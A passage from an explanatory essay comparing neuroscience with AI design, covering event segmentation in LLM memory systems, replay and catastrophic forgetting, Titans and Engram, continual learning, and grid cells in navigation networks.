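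EM-LLM's ability to handle very long texts has held up better. It found a short code hidden in 10 million tokens of text, although its window held only a few thousand tokens at a time. Finding an exact code is much easier than understanding a book, but the small models Fountas and colleagues used could not have processed a text that long on their own. The method needs a lot of storage. Fountas and colleagues estimate that the keys and values for a million tokens take up about 488 gigabytes in a 32-layer model, so EM-LLM keeps most of them in a computer's main memory or on disk. A follow-up, *Hierarchical Episodic Memory in LLMs via Multi-Scale Event Organization*, groups events at several time scales, much as people see a meal as part of an evening out.

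### Memory for long conversations

More recent work applies the same idea to AI agents that have to remember months of conversation. These systems usually store text and search it when the user asks a question. Two common tests are LoCoMo, which has ten conversations of about 16,000 tokens each, and LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, each about a history of around 115,000 tokens.

*ES-Mem* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) follows event segmentation theory most explicitly. It uses a language model to name the topic of each turn in the conversation. A program looks for points where the topics of neighbouring turns have little in common, and the language model then checks whether the speakers really changed subject or purpose. ES-Mem also stores a description of each transition, such as "Topic A ended", and searches these descriptions first. This is based on the finding that people use event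 boundaries as access points when they search their memory.

With GPT-4o-mini, ES-Mem answered 72.4% of the LongMemEval-S questions correctly, compared with 60.9% for ordinary retrieval and 56.9% when the model was given the full text. On LoCoMo, it scored 45.6 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, only slightly above the 45.1 scored by Mem0, which extracts facts from the conversation. These comparisons involve whole systems, so they do not show how much the episode boundaries contributed. Removing segmentation hurt ES-Mem on questions that combined several facts or involved time, but removing the original conversation text hurt it most.

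LycheeMemory V2 provides a better test. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LycheeMemory V2*, define surprise by meaning instead of by the probability of the next token. Their program turns each exchange between user and assistant into a vector. It then compares the new exchange with the average of the current segment and with the previous exchange:

surprise = 1 − the higher of the two similarities.

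If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.4, the surprise is 0.6. The program combines this with a measure of how much the new exchange would weaken the segment's coherence and a factor that favors ending long segments. A language model then turns each finished segment into separate records of facts, events and preferences.

In *Beyond Memory Construction*, Cai, Deng and colleagues (2026) present a system called Threader. They trained a small language model to decide whether each new turn continues the current topic. Threader then stores the text of each topic without rewriting it.

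Both groups replaced their boundaries with fixed-size pieces and left the rest of the system unchanged. The table compares their results with those for EM-LLM using surprise alone.

| System and test | Boundaries based on surprise or topic | Fixed-size pieces |
|---|---|---|
| EM-LLM with Mistral, LongBench | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| EM-LLM with Llama 3.1, LongBench | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| LycheeMemory V2, LoCoMo | 89.2 | 82.4 |
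| Threader, LongMemEval, 5 pieces retrieved | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| Threader, LongMemEval, 12 pieces retrieved | 90.6 | 85.6 |

The gain for LycheeMemory V2 is substantial, but other changes to the system affected accuracy about as much. Accuracy fell to 80.8% when the system stored summaries instead of detailed records, and to 81.6% when it could no longer carry names and references from one segment to the next.

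Threader's results depend on how much the system retrieves. When it retrieved five pieces, topic boundaries worked almost exactly as well as 500-token chunks. With 12 pieces, they did five points better. The comparison fixes the number of pieces but not their length, so some of the gain could come from retrieving more text. Cai and colleagues also trained the segmenter partly on session boundaries from LongMemEval, the benchmark they then used to test it. Chunk size mattered much more than where the chunks ended, since accuracy with five pieces fell to 63.6% when the chunks were 2,000 tokens long.

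Event boundaries help with video too. In *EMMA* (2026), replacing them with fixed windows lowered accuracy by between 2.2 and 7.4 points.

Summaries can be a worse problem than badly placed boundaries. With GPT-5-mini answering the questions, Threader scored 90.6% on LongMemEval and Mem0 scored 57.2%. Cai and colleagues found that Mem0 lost more of the relevant evidence as sessions became longer and more mixed. Rewriting also required a lot of computation, with one system, A-Mem, processing 21 times as many tokens as the original conversation contained.

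### Long context in 2026

A model that can read the whole history and use it well may not need to divide it into events. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet et al., 2025) found that GPT-4, versions of Claude and o1-mini had trouble with related events even in texts of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, though those models are now old.

Li and colleagues report results for two small OpenAI models on LongMemEval-S. Given the full history, GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, answered 45.6% of the questions correctly, and GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025, answered 66.2%. LycheeMemory V2 also improved, from 78.8% to 92.2%, so its lead narrowed only from 33 points to 26.

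On the much shorter LoCoMo conversations, GPT-4.1-mini scored 84.8% when given the full context, higher than with any of the nine other memory systems that Li and colleagues compared with their own. One of these, Nemori, also bases its segmentation on event segmentation theory, and it scored 79.4%. Dividing a conversation into events therefore does not guarantee better results than giving the model the whole conversation.

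Li and colleagues did not test any of the leading models of 2026, which may use long histories better. But even a model that reads a million tokens perfectly would need another memory for a history of ten million, and rereading everything for each question takes a lot of computation. These are good reasons to store and retrieve selected pieces, but they apply equally to pieces of any kind.

### Human events or sensible pieces?

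Studies of document search suggest that the exact method of dividing documents often matters little. *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (2026) compared eight methods and found that those requiring heavy computation rarely gave consistent gains over simple ones. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that splitting documents into fixed-size pieces was competitive with more complex methods and much faster.

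*Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) tested a nearly arbitrary way of dividing text, called content-defined chunking, which typically places cuts according to a numerical fingerprint of the text, regardless of its meaning. In English, searches found 95.0% of the relevant evidence with this method, 96.7% with fixed-size pieces and 96.8% with a method that tries to keep paragraphs whole. The differences are small, but the study was not precise enough to show that the methods are equally good.

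These findings are compatible with the gains for conversations. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), dividing text by meaning gave statistically significant gains mainly on documents that researchers had made by joining unrelated texts. In ordinary documents the subject tends to change gradually, so there is often no clear place to cut. Conversations with an assistant are more like the joined texts. A user may ask about a recipe, then a tax form, then a holiday, and each history in LongMemEval-S contains about 50 sessions. A fixed-size piece could easily contain the end of one subject and the start of another.

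So it does matter how a system divides its input, at least when the input has distinct topics. But there is only weak evidence that the divisions should match the ones people make. Threader uses a classifier trained on session boundaries and labels produced by a language model, with no measure of surprise. LycheeMemory V2 ends segments partly because they are getting long. Li and colleagues also varied the threshold for ending a segment from 0.3 to 0.7, and accuracy changed by only about one point. Accuracy would probably have changed more if the system had to find the same boundaries as people.

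EM-LLM also resembles people less closely than its name suggests. Fountas and colleagues found that surprise-based boundaries were closer to human ones than equal blocks were. But the methods differed very little on standard measures of correlation and distance, so the researchers used another measure that took more account of uncertainty in the human data. Kumar and colleagues linked human boundaries to Bayesian surprise, which measures how much new information changes one's expectations, whereas EM-LLM's formula measures only how improbable a token was. For example, an unusual surname is improbable but may not change what a listener expects to happen next.

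Human boundaries may not be the best ones for a machine. In the podcast data, boundaries based on surprise alone grouped similar keys together about as well as human boundaries did, and refined boundaries grouped them better. Fountas and colleagues did not test whether human boundaries led to better answers. Researchers could test this by giving the same model the same amount of retrieved text, divided at boundaries marked by people, at changes of topic, or at random places that produce pieces of the same average length.

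The best divisions for a computer probably also differ from the best ones for a person, who has to divide experience more or less as it happens and cannot keep a complete recording. *Graceful forgetting* distinguishes this online segmentation, which uses only what came before a boundary, from offline segmentation, which also uses what came after and so can be better informed. A computer can store a whole conversation and divide it later, or divide it differently for each question. Event segmentation theory gave engineers the good idea of dividing memories where the situation changes, but they can use it without reproducing the moment-by-moment surprise that people may rely on to detect those changes.

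## Replay and learning after training

A doctor remembers particular patients and also becomes better at diagnosis. A language model can do something like remembering patients by keeping notes on each case, but if its weights stay fixed, those cases don't change the model itself. The obvious remedy is to keep training the model while people use it. The main technical obstacle is that neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they learn something new.

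### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the rapid loss of earlier learning when a network trains only on new material. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989 under the name "catastrophic interference". A network with two weights is enough to show it:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂.

In task A, the input (1, 1) should give 1. Suppose training produces the weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.5, which give the right answer. In task B, the input (1, 0) should give 0. Only w₁ affects this answer, so training on task B lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ unchanged. The network now gets task B right, but its answer to task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

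The network has room for both tasks, since the weights (0, 1) solve both. Training on task B doesn't reach those weights because its data contain no information about task A. Alternating between the tasks solves the problem. Correcting the answer to A by raising both weights equally gives (0.25, 0.75), and training on B again gives (0, 0.75). The answer to A is now 0.75, and each further round halves the remaining error.

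### Two learning systems

Complementary learning systems theory, which James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed in 1995, holds that the brain avoids catastrophic forgetting by using two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. During replay, the hippocampus reactivates stored experiences, and the cortex learns a little from each one, with new experiences mixed in among old ones.

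Roscow, Chua and colleagues (2021) retell the theory's best-known example in *Learning offline*. A network had learned to classify living things by their characteristics. Training it on the penguin, which has feathers and wings but swims like a fish and cannot fly, made it worse at classifying other birds. When the training mixed the penguin with other birds, the network learned to classify both.

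Dharshan Kumaran, Demis Hassabis and McClelland updated the theory in 2016. It holds that intelligent agents "must possess two learning systems", according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *How Insights into Human Learning Can Foster Smarter Artificial Intelligence*. In the update, replay also gives some experiences more weight than others. An animal that met a predator on one trip in a thousand could replay that trip fifty times, and its cortex would then learn more from the encounter than its frequency alone would justify.

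There is good evidence that replay helps animals learn. In the 1990s, researchers found that place cells that fired together while a rat explored a maze did so again while it rested elsewhere. Replay happens during brief bursts of hippocampal activity called sharp-wave ripples, and rats learn more slowly when researchers disrupt these bursts. In a control reported by DeepMind (2019), the same disruption had no effect on learning when it came 200 milliseconds out of step with replay. As of 2021, however, Roscow and colleagues knew of no experiment that had created a replay event from scratch and improved an animal's memory.

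The theory's argument doesn't depend on biology, because any network that uses the same weights for many tasks can overwrite what it has learned. But the argument shows only that such a network needs old examples. A brain needs some organ to supply them because it has no archive of its past experience, whereas a computer can store the data.

### Replay in the Atari network

DQN, the Atari-playing program that DeepMind published in 2015, is the standard example of replay succeeding in AI. For each possible joystick movement, DQN estimates a Q-value, the total reward it can expect after that movement, with later rewards counting for less. It learns in four steps:

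1. **It plays.** It usually chooses the movement with the highest Q-value, and occasionally a random one.
2. **It stores what happened.** Each record contains the screen s, the movement a, the reward r and the next screen s′. The store, called a replay buffer, holds the most recent million records.
3. **It draws a small random batch** of records from the buffer.
4. **It corrects its estimates.** For each record, backpropagation moves Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is slightly less than 1 and the maximum is over the movements possible at the next screen.

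Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best Q-value at the next screen is 3 and γ is 0.9. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the estimate rises from 2 towards 3.7.

Without the replay buffer, DQN would train on successive screens, which are nearly identical. If it spent a minute at the left edge of the screen, it would train on nothing else for that minute and could forget how to play on the right. Random batches mix old situations with new ones and let DQN learn from the same record many times.

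DeepMind's 2015 paper tested its Atari-playing network with replay removed. The average score fell from about 317 to about 10 in Breakout and from about 2,894 to 1,003 in Seaquest. Keeping replay but removing a second copy of the network, which is updated only occasionally and supplies the learning targets, lowered the Seaquest score even more, to 823. Replay was therefore important to this design, but its success also depended on the second network.

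In 2016, DeepMind researchers replaced the replay buffer with many copies of the program playing at the same time. Since the copies were in different situations, the network still learned from varied data. The new method beat the best previous Atari results in half the training time, on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Playing in parallel would not protect a skill that none of the copies was still practising, so it replaces only part of what replay does.

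The history also complicates the claim that AI took replay from neuroscience. The engineer Long-Ji Lin proposed experience replay in 1992 to get more training out of limited experience. Matthew Wilson and McNaughton published their recordings of replay in sleeping rats in 1994, and complementary learning systems theory followed a year later. Neuroscientists had predicted something like replay earlier, and relevant recordings go back to the 1980s, but Roscow and colleagues describe the two lines of research as independent. KDnuggets' *Recreating Imagination* (2019) names a 1992 paper on experience replay as an influence on DQN.

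DQN's designers also knew the neuroscience, and their paper calls replay biologically inspired. The theory may well have encouraged them to use replay, and Hassabis and colleagues claim this kind of encouragement as one of the benefits of neuroscience, but the method already existed. This fits the broader view in Gershman's *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?* (2024) that ideas have flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience.

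DQN shares the general idea of replay with the brain, but the details differ. DQN stores exact copies of its experiences and replays them at random, whereas rats replay more after a reward. Later programs came closer to what rats do by favouring experiences with large prediction errors, which made learning faster. That choice also makes sense without any knowledge of rats, because a large error shows that an estimate needs correcting.

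### Titans

DQN's replay took place during training. Titans, a family of models from Google Research, has a memory that goes on learning while the model is in use. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, combine attention over a limited window with a small neural network, M, whose weights change as the model reads. M learns to return a value v when it receives a key k. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²,

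the squared distance between what it returns and the right value. The gradient of this error, ∇ℓ, shows how the error would change with each weight, and Behrouz and colleagues use it as their measure of surprise. The memory then changes in two steps:

Sₜ = ηSₜ₋₁ − θ∇ℓ

Mₜ = (1 − α)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ.

Here θ controls how much the current surprise counts, η how much of the previous update carries over, and α how much of the old memory fades. The model sets all three for each token, using rules it learned in ordinary training.

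Suppose M is a single number that multiplies the key and starts at 0, with θ = 0.25, η = 0.5 and α = 0.1. A token arrives with key 1 and value 1. The gradient is 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, so S = 0.5 and M becomes 0.5. The next token has key 1 and value 0.5, exactly as M predicts, so its gradient is 0. But half of the previous update carries over, and M becomes

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7.

The carry-over is called momentum. Behrouz and colleagues justify it by the way a surprising event holds people's attention, so that they also remember what came next. The equation does something different from this human effect. In the example, momentum moves M further towards the surprising value, 1, and away from the value that followed it.

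Titans uses a general idea from psychology, that surprising events are more memorable. Behrouz and colleagues point out that its update rule is equivalent to gradient descent with momentum and weight decay, which engineers already used to train networks. Because the updates depend on error, Titans also fails one of Park's requirements for a hippocampal memory.

Titans outperforms other models of equal size, but its lead on ordinary language tests is small. Among models with 760 million parameters and the same training data, two versions of Titans averaged 52.5% on eight tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best rival that combined attention with a recurrent network. A third version of Titans scored 50.9%.

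The advantage was much larger on long texts. On the hardest test of finding an item hidden in 16,000 tokens, the best version of Titans scored 95.2%, while three recurrent models scored zero. Titans' memory alone, without attention, scored 80.6%. The comparison did not include a transformer.

Forgetting and momentum both improved the memory's score on a long-text test. The memory alone scored 92.7%, compared with 85.6% without forgetting and 87.1% without momentum. Removing a convolution, an ordinary component unrelated to memory research, lowered the score to 90.3%.

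In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built their own small version of Titans, whose code Google had not released. Adding the memory improved their model's ranking of films from 0.34 to 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but an established recommendation model scored 0.45. They also froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new text. Accuracy changed only in the fourth decimal place over 50 passes, then slowly declined. They suggest that the frozen parts may have supplied keys and values that no longer suited the changing memory. Their version was too small to refute Google's results, but it shows that continued changes to a memory don't necessarily improve it.

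Google researchers followed Titans with Atlas, whose memory learns from a window of recent tokens at once, and Hope, which has several memories that change at different speeds. Hope is closer to complementary learning systems theory, but in that theory a fast store trains a slow one, and different speeds alone do not provide that. Atlas and Hope both did somewhat better than Titans in Google's comparisons of small models.

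### Engram

DeepSeek's Engram is a lookup table that shares its name with the neuroscience term for the physical trace a memory leaves in the brain. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) briefly mention sparse brain activity in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, but they based the design on N-grams, short runs of consecutive words that engineers used to model language long before the transformer.

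Engram addresses a real inefficiency. An ordinary transformer can need about six layers of computation to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". The first layers represent only the country, later ones a royal title, and the sixth the person. Engram replaces some of this work with a lookup:

1. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
2. A fixed formula, called a hash function, turns each of these phrases into row numbers in several tables. Unrelated phrases sometimes share a row, so Engram uses eight tables for each length of phrase.
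3. It joins the rows and computes a key and a value from them.
4. It compares the key with the model's current state to get a gate between 0 and 1, multiplies the value by the gate, and adds the result to the state.

If the value is (2, −1), a gate of 0.9 adds (1.8, −0.9), and a gate of 0.1 adds (0.2, −0.1). The gate lets the model ignore a row that does not fit the context. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who wrote *The Pianoplayers*. The gate was between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers" but only 0.035 on "The".

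Little in Engram besides its name comes from neuroscience. Its tables stay fixed after training, so it does not learn during use and cannot store new events or replay old ones.

In a comparison by Cheng and colleagues, Engram outperformed a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few of its many subnetworks for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion of them for each token and trained on the same 262 billion tokens. Engram raised the score from 57.4 to 60.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 50.9 to 55.9 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. They attribute the gain in reasoning to the work that lookups save the model, and found that Engram's fifth layer most resembled about the twelfth layer of the other model.

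On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, the two models were almost equal, at 19.4 and 19.2. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger model, scores 52.4, and Chen and colleagues found that setting its Engram tables to zero lowered its score by 36.8 points. Like lesion studies in people, this result shows where the trained model stores its facts, but not whether a model trained without the tables would lack them. In the matched comparison, a model trained without the tables scored nearly as well as the one with them.

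### How deployed models learn

Engram is already widely used. DeepSeek (2026) released V4.1-Flash in September with 196 billion parameters in Engram's tables and 552 billion in the rest of the model, and a recent Qwen model has a similar layer. So the memory used in deployed models is the kind that does not change after training.

In late 2026, most deployed AI systems still stop learning when training ends, as Zador and colleagues complain. A self-driving car that meets an unusual junction learns from it only when the company pools data from its fleet and sends out a new model. An image classifier trained at one hospital performs worse at another with different scanners and cannot correct itself. Language models rely on retrieval, long context windows and occasional further training, which Zador and colleagues call "workarounds".

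Forgetting is only one reason developers keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is "loss of certification", not computing time. The benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests that a model accumulates after release apply to one set of weights. If the weights change, the operator can no longer be sure the results hold. A hippocampal module would have the same problem if it changed the model's behaviour. Notes can change behaviour too, but an operator can read them and delete a bad one.

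It is also unclear whether all learning should take place in the weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared methods that improve a model's prompts, update its weights or compress its context. Methods based on distillation, in which a model learns to imitate another model's outputs, accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning during use handled changed facts best but was sensitive to unreliable rewards. The paper concludes that some changes require updating the weights, while external tools are enough for others.

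### Is a hippocampus the answer?

Zador and colleagues argue that the workarounds "simulate memory without implementing learning", and that the brain's combination of fast and slow learning is an architectural solution. This is a better argument for learning from the brain than most, because it starts from something AI systems fail to do. The workarounds also have clear limits. An agent that added 100,000 tokens of work a day would fill DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's million-token window in ten days, whereas knowledge in the weights takes up no room in the window and doesn't need to be reread.

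But the theory's solution does not require a hippocampus. Saved logs can serve as the fast store and the model's weights as the slow learner. Training on a mixture of logs and older data then serves as replay. Developers can already do this when they retrain a model.

Current models do not learn frequently from each user. A person learns from every day at work, while a new version of a model may take months and is usually the same for everybody. An engineer could try training a separate copy for each user every night, but old data would add to the computation required. If nine-tenths of each night's training data were old, learning from 100,000 new tokens would require training on a million. A good replay system might need much less old data by selecting the examples most at risk of being forgotten, and further study of the brain could help show how to select them.

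There is therefore a strong case for two speeds of learning, but a much weaker one for copying the hippocampal circuit. To strengthen the case for copying, a hippocampal module would have to teach a model a job better, or with less computation, than nightly training on saved logs and old data. The main published tests of Titans and Engram compare them with other architectures, not with this simpler method.

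## What grid cells compute and whether trained networks develop them

Grid cells are the other brain mechanism that researchers most often propose to copy. A robot can track its position with two coordinates, so the question is whether the grid code has some advantage. One popular argument that it does is that some neural networks seemed to develop grid cells on their own.

### The grid code

A grid cell's firing map is roughly the sum of three simple waves. Imagine parallel stripes across the floor of a room, with a wave that rises to 1 along the middle of each stripe and falls to −1 halfway between stripes. Now add two more waves with the same spacing, turned by 60 and 120 degrees. The sum at position x is

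cos(k₁·x) + cos(k₂·x) + cos(k₃·x),

where the vectors k have equal length and give the directions of the waves. At the centre of a firing spot all three waves are at their peak, so the sum is 3. Halfway between two neighbouring spots, one wave is at its peak and the other two are at their lowest, so the sum is −1. A neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, so it stays silent there, and what remains is a hexagonal pattern of spots. Two waves at right angles would give a square grid. One wave alone gives stripes, and the brain has neurons with striped firing maps too, called band cells.

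Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in a module share a spacing and orientation, and their patterns differ only by a shift. A rodent has a handful of modules with different spacings, each with thousands of cells, according to *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026), a review of theories about why the brain uses this code.

One module cannot tell the animal where it is, because its pattern of activity repeats across the floor, but several modules together can. Take a corridor with numbered positions, and three modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 positions. Each module records only the remainder after dividing the position by its period, called the phase. Position 23 has the phases

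(2, 3, 3),

because 23 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and of 3 when divided by 4 or 5. No other position from 0 to 59 has these phases. Two positions that agree in all three modules must differ by a multiple of 3, 4 and 5, and the smallest such number is 60. With one cell for each phase, 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 cells can distinguish 60 positions. Place cells that each marked a single position would need 60.

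This code makes movement and distance easy to compute. One step forward adds 1 to every phase, and each module goes back to 0 when it reaches its period, so (2, 3, 3) becomes (0, 0, 4), which is position 24. Unlike decimal digits, the modules never carry anything over to one another. A goal at position 41 has the phases (2, 1, 1). Subtracting the phases of position 23 in each module, and wrapping around where the result is negative, gives (0, 2, 3), the phases of 18, which is the distance to the goal.

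The code's weakness is that a small slip can cause a large error. If the last module slips from 3 to 4, the phases become (2, 3, 4), which belong to position 59. An animal can catch many such errors if it uses only part of the range. In a corridor with 30 positions, for instance, a reading of 59 must be an error.

### How a network can shift the pattern

The leading explanation of how neurons update this code is the continuous attractor network. The simplest version is a ring of neurons, each of which excites its neighbours and inhibits the rest. A single bump of activity forms and stays in place, even without input.

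Two more rings move the bump. Each neuron in the "right" ring fires when the bump is at its position and the animal is moving right, and it excites the neuron one place further right on the main ring. The "left" ring does the same for leftward movement. The two rings' effects balance when the animal is still, but when it moves right, the right ring's input is stronger and the bump shifts right.

With five neurons numbered 0 to 4, a bump at 3 moves to 4 and then back to 0, like the module with period 5. In two dimensions, the ring becomes a sheet whose opposite edges join, forming a torus, the surface of a doughnut. As a rat walks in a straight line, the bump leaves one edge of the sheet and returns at the opposite edge, so the same cells fire repeatedly. *Accurate path integration in continuous attractor network models of grid cells* (2008), by Yoram Burak and Ila Fiete, describes a well-known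 version of this model.

The biological evidence for such networks is good. Dorrell and Whittington report that experiments have confirmed a ring of this kind in the fruit fly. The rodent entorhinal cortex has cells that fire in a grid pattern only when the animal faces a particular direction, and their estimated connections to ordinary grid cells have the shift that the model predicts. Simultaneous recordings from many grid cells also show that their joint activity lies on a torus. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027) cites evidence of this torus in ten-day-old rat pups, before their eyes open. At least part of the structure therefore seems to be in place before a rat learns to navigate.

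### What the code is for

The oldest explanation of grid cells is that they perform path integration. The shifted patterns within a module suit this task well because, wherever the animal is in the room, a step north always moves activity from one cell to the cell whose pattern lies one step further north. Experiments support this explanation. In mice, removing a type of receptor from the region around the entorhinal cortex disrupted grid cells but not other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington call the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, are more cautious because it is hard to disrupt grid cells without affecting the rest of the region.

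Another account, efficient coding, holds that grid cells encode the most information about position with the fewest neurons or the least activity. Dorrell and Whittington argue that this cannot fully explain grid cells. When one cell in a module fires the same way at two places because its pattern repeats, so does every other cell in the module, and the module cannot distinguish the two places. Cells with several irregularly placed firing fields would usually carry more information.

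A third account says that the code preserves distance. If g(x) is the activity of the whole population at position x, a short step Δx should satisfy

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ ≈ s‖Δx‖,

where s is a constant. A step of 10 centimetres should then change the activity by the same amount in any direction and anywhere in the room. Optimising a code for this can produce hexagonal grids, but their orientations fall into two groups 30 degrees apart, whereas the grids in a real module all line up. Adding path integration to the requirements lines them up.

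Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the best code only when the code must meet a combination of requirements. They computed the best codes for a small population of neurons whose activity could not be negative. One requirement they varied was how other neurons read the code. A linear readout takes a weighted sum of the cells' activity, while a nonlinear one can respond to a particular combination of cells.

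| | Path integration not required | Path integration required |
|---|---|---|
| **Linear readout** | Place cells | One module of grid cells |
| **Nonlinear readout** | Cells with several irregular firing fields | Several modules of grid cells |

Only the last case matches the brain. The measure used in that case comes from Dorrell and Whittington's own earlier work, and they know of only one other model that develops several modules without having them built in. When there were more neurons than positions to distinguish, place cells were best in all four cases.

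This explanation helps neuroscience but weakens the case for copying grid cells in AI. If it is right, grid cells suit a system with few neurons, whose activity cannot be negative. A computer can store positive and negative coordinates to many decimal places in two small pieces of memory, so the reasons the brain uses a grid code may not apply to a machine.

The hexagonal firing pattern may be the least important feature of grid cells. In *The Principle of Isomorphism*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that either path integration or the preservation of distance leads to a torus, provided that activity is bounded and the code has no edges. They then built a network containing a torus and varied the torus's size. Hexagonal firing maps appeared only at intermediate sizes, so something besides the task must explain them. The maps were diffuse with a small torus and closer to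 square with a large one.

### Stripes instead of grids

*Neural strategy of cognitive map representation informs position encoding in visual transformer* (Chu, He and colleagues, 2026) questions whether grid cells do the path integration. The Peking University team simulated one circuit of band cells, one of grid cells, and one in which band cells fed into grid cells. Each circuit had a total of 225, 400, 625 or 900 neurons and had to follow a random walk of 1,200 steps from slightly noisy velocity signals.

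The band-cell circuit was accurate with only 225 neurons. The grid-cell circuit needed 900 to come close to the same accuracy, and with 225 or 400 its errors were about ten times as large. Grid cells need more neurons because a grid sheet requires 10 × 10 = 100 to distinguish ten phases in each of two directions, while band cells require two rings of ten, or 20 in all. Doubling the resolution raises these numbers to 400 and 40.

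This test used extremely few neurons, however. The grid-cell circuit had five modules of five sheets each, so 225 neurons left only nine per sheet, in a three-by-three square. Real modules have thousands of cells. Chu and colleagues also added noise to the velocity signals but not to the neurons, so the test does not show which circuit would cope better with unreliable neurons. The test still shows that a periodic code can integrate paths without grids. Two sets of stripes in different directions amount to a pair of coordinates that wrap around, which is fairly close to what an engineer would have used.

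Chu and colleagues think grid cells measure distance instead. They trained networks to preserve either straight-line distance or "Manhattan" distance, which adds the east–west and north–south parts of a journey. A point 3 metres east and 4 metres north is 5 metres away in a straight line and 7 metres away by Manhattan distance. Training on straight-line distance produced hexagonal grids, and training on Manhattan distance produced stripes. Chu and colleagues also used the hexagonal geometry to design positional encodings for vision models.

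Their theory predicts that cutting off movement signals to grid cells would do little harm to an animal's navigation in the dark, while cutting them off to band cells would do a lot. That result would be a problem for the standard attractor model, in which movement signals act on the grid cells' own circuit.

### Networks that developed grids

According to the convergence argument, if an artificial network is given no information about the brain but still develops grid cells when it learns to navigate, the grid code is probably a good solution to the problem and not just an accident of evolution.

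In *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Cueva and Wei (2018) trained a recurrent network of 100 units to report a simulated animal's x and y coordinates from its speed and direction. The training penalised high activity and large weights. Some units developed grid-like firing maps. Others fired in bands or along walls, as some entorhinal cells do, and most of the rest had stable but irregular maps. The units that fired along walls appeared before the grid-like ones, which is roughly the order in which such cells appear in young rats.

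The match was only partial. In square arenas the networks formed rectangular grids, whereas a rat's grids are usually hexagonal even in a square box. The networks' patterns also repeated only a few times. Cueva and Wei suggested that a larger network might produce finer grids, and that rats raised in a single square enclosure might develop square ones.

Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018), in *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, also tested whether the grids were useful. This DeepMind team trained a recurrent network to turn velocity signals into the activity of simulated place cells. The network had another layer between the recurrent units and the output. During training, the team randomly switched off half the units in this layer at a time, a technique called dropout. Units in this layer developed patterns that looked roughly hexagonal.

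The team then built this network into a larger one and trained the whole agent by reinforcement learning to reach goals in virtual mazes. The agent navigated as well as a professional game player, according to Synced (2018). Nautilus' *Artificial Neural Nets Grow Brainlike Navigation Cells* reports that it did far better than agents without grid units and took shortcuts through newly opened doors. Banino and colleagues took the shortcuts as evidence of vector-based navigation. In this kind of navigation, the agent works out the direct route to a goal from its own position and the goal's, as in the subtraction of phases above. When they silenced the grid units, the agent became much less accurate at measuring distance and direction.

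DeepMind described the results as "compelling support" for the theory that grid cells provide a geometric framework for navigation. The silencing test shows that the trained agent relied on these units. But like the test that removed Engram's tables, it does not show that an agent trained without such units would have failed.

Sorscher and colleagues, who were trying to explain why grids emerge, found that Banino's best units had no higher grid scores than smoothed random noise. A grid score measures how much better a firing map matches itself when rotated by 60 degrees than by other angles. The network also could not path integrate outside its training arena. When a wall disappeared and the simulated animal walked past it, the units' activity usually stayed at its values for the edge.

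Sorscher and colleagues obtained much more regular hexagons from a simpler recurrent network. To do this, they prevented the hidden units from having negative activity and added a "surround", a ring of inhibition around the central firing field, to the simulated place cells that the network had to predict. A mild penalty on large weights also let the network keep track of position outside the arena.

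### The dispute over targets

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how likely networks that learn path integration are to develop grids. Fiete also co-authored the attractor model described above, and MIT's McGovern Institute summarised the study in *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain*. The team trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres wide, varying the architecture, training method and form of output. Most networks learned to locate the animal to within 10 centimetres, but few developed grids, even though a network needed only one sufficiently grid-like unit to be counted as having them.

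Whether the networks developed grids depended on the form of their output. Networks trained to report x and y coordinates, or distance and angle, did not develop grids, and neither did networks trained to predict place cells with simple bell-shaped firing fields. Grids appeared only when the simulated place cells had a surround of a very specific form, and real place cells don't have such surrounds.

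Some mathematics explains why the surround matters. In one dimension, a bell-shaped field with height a and width σ contains waves of frequency k with a strength proportional to

aσe^(−σ²k²/2).

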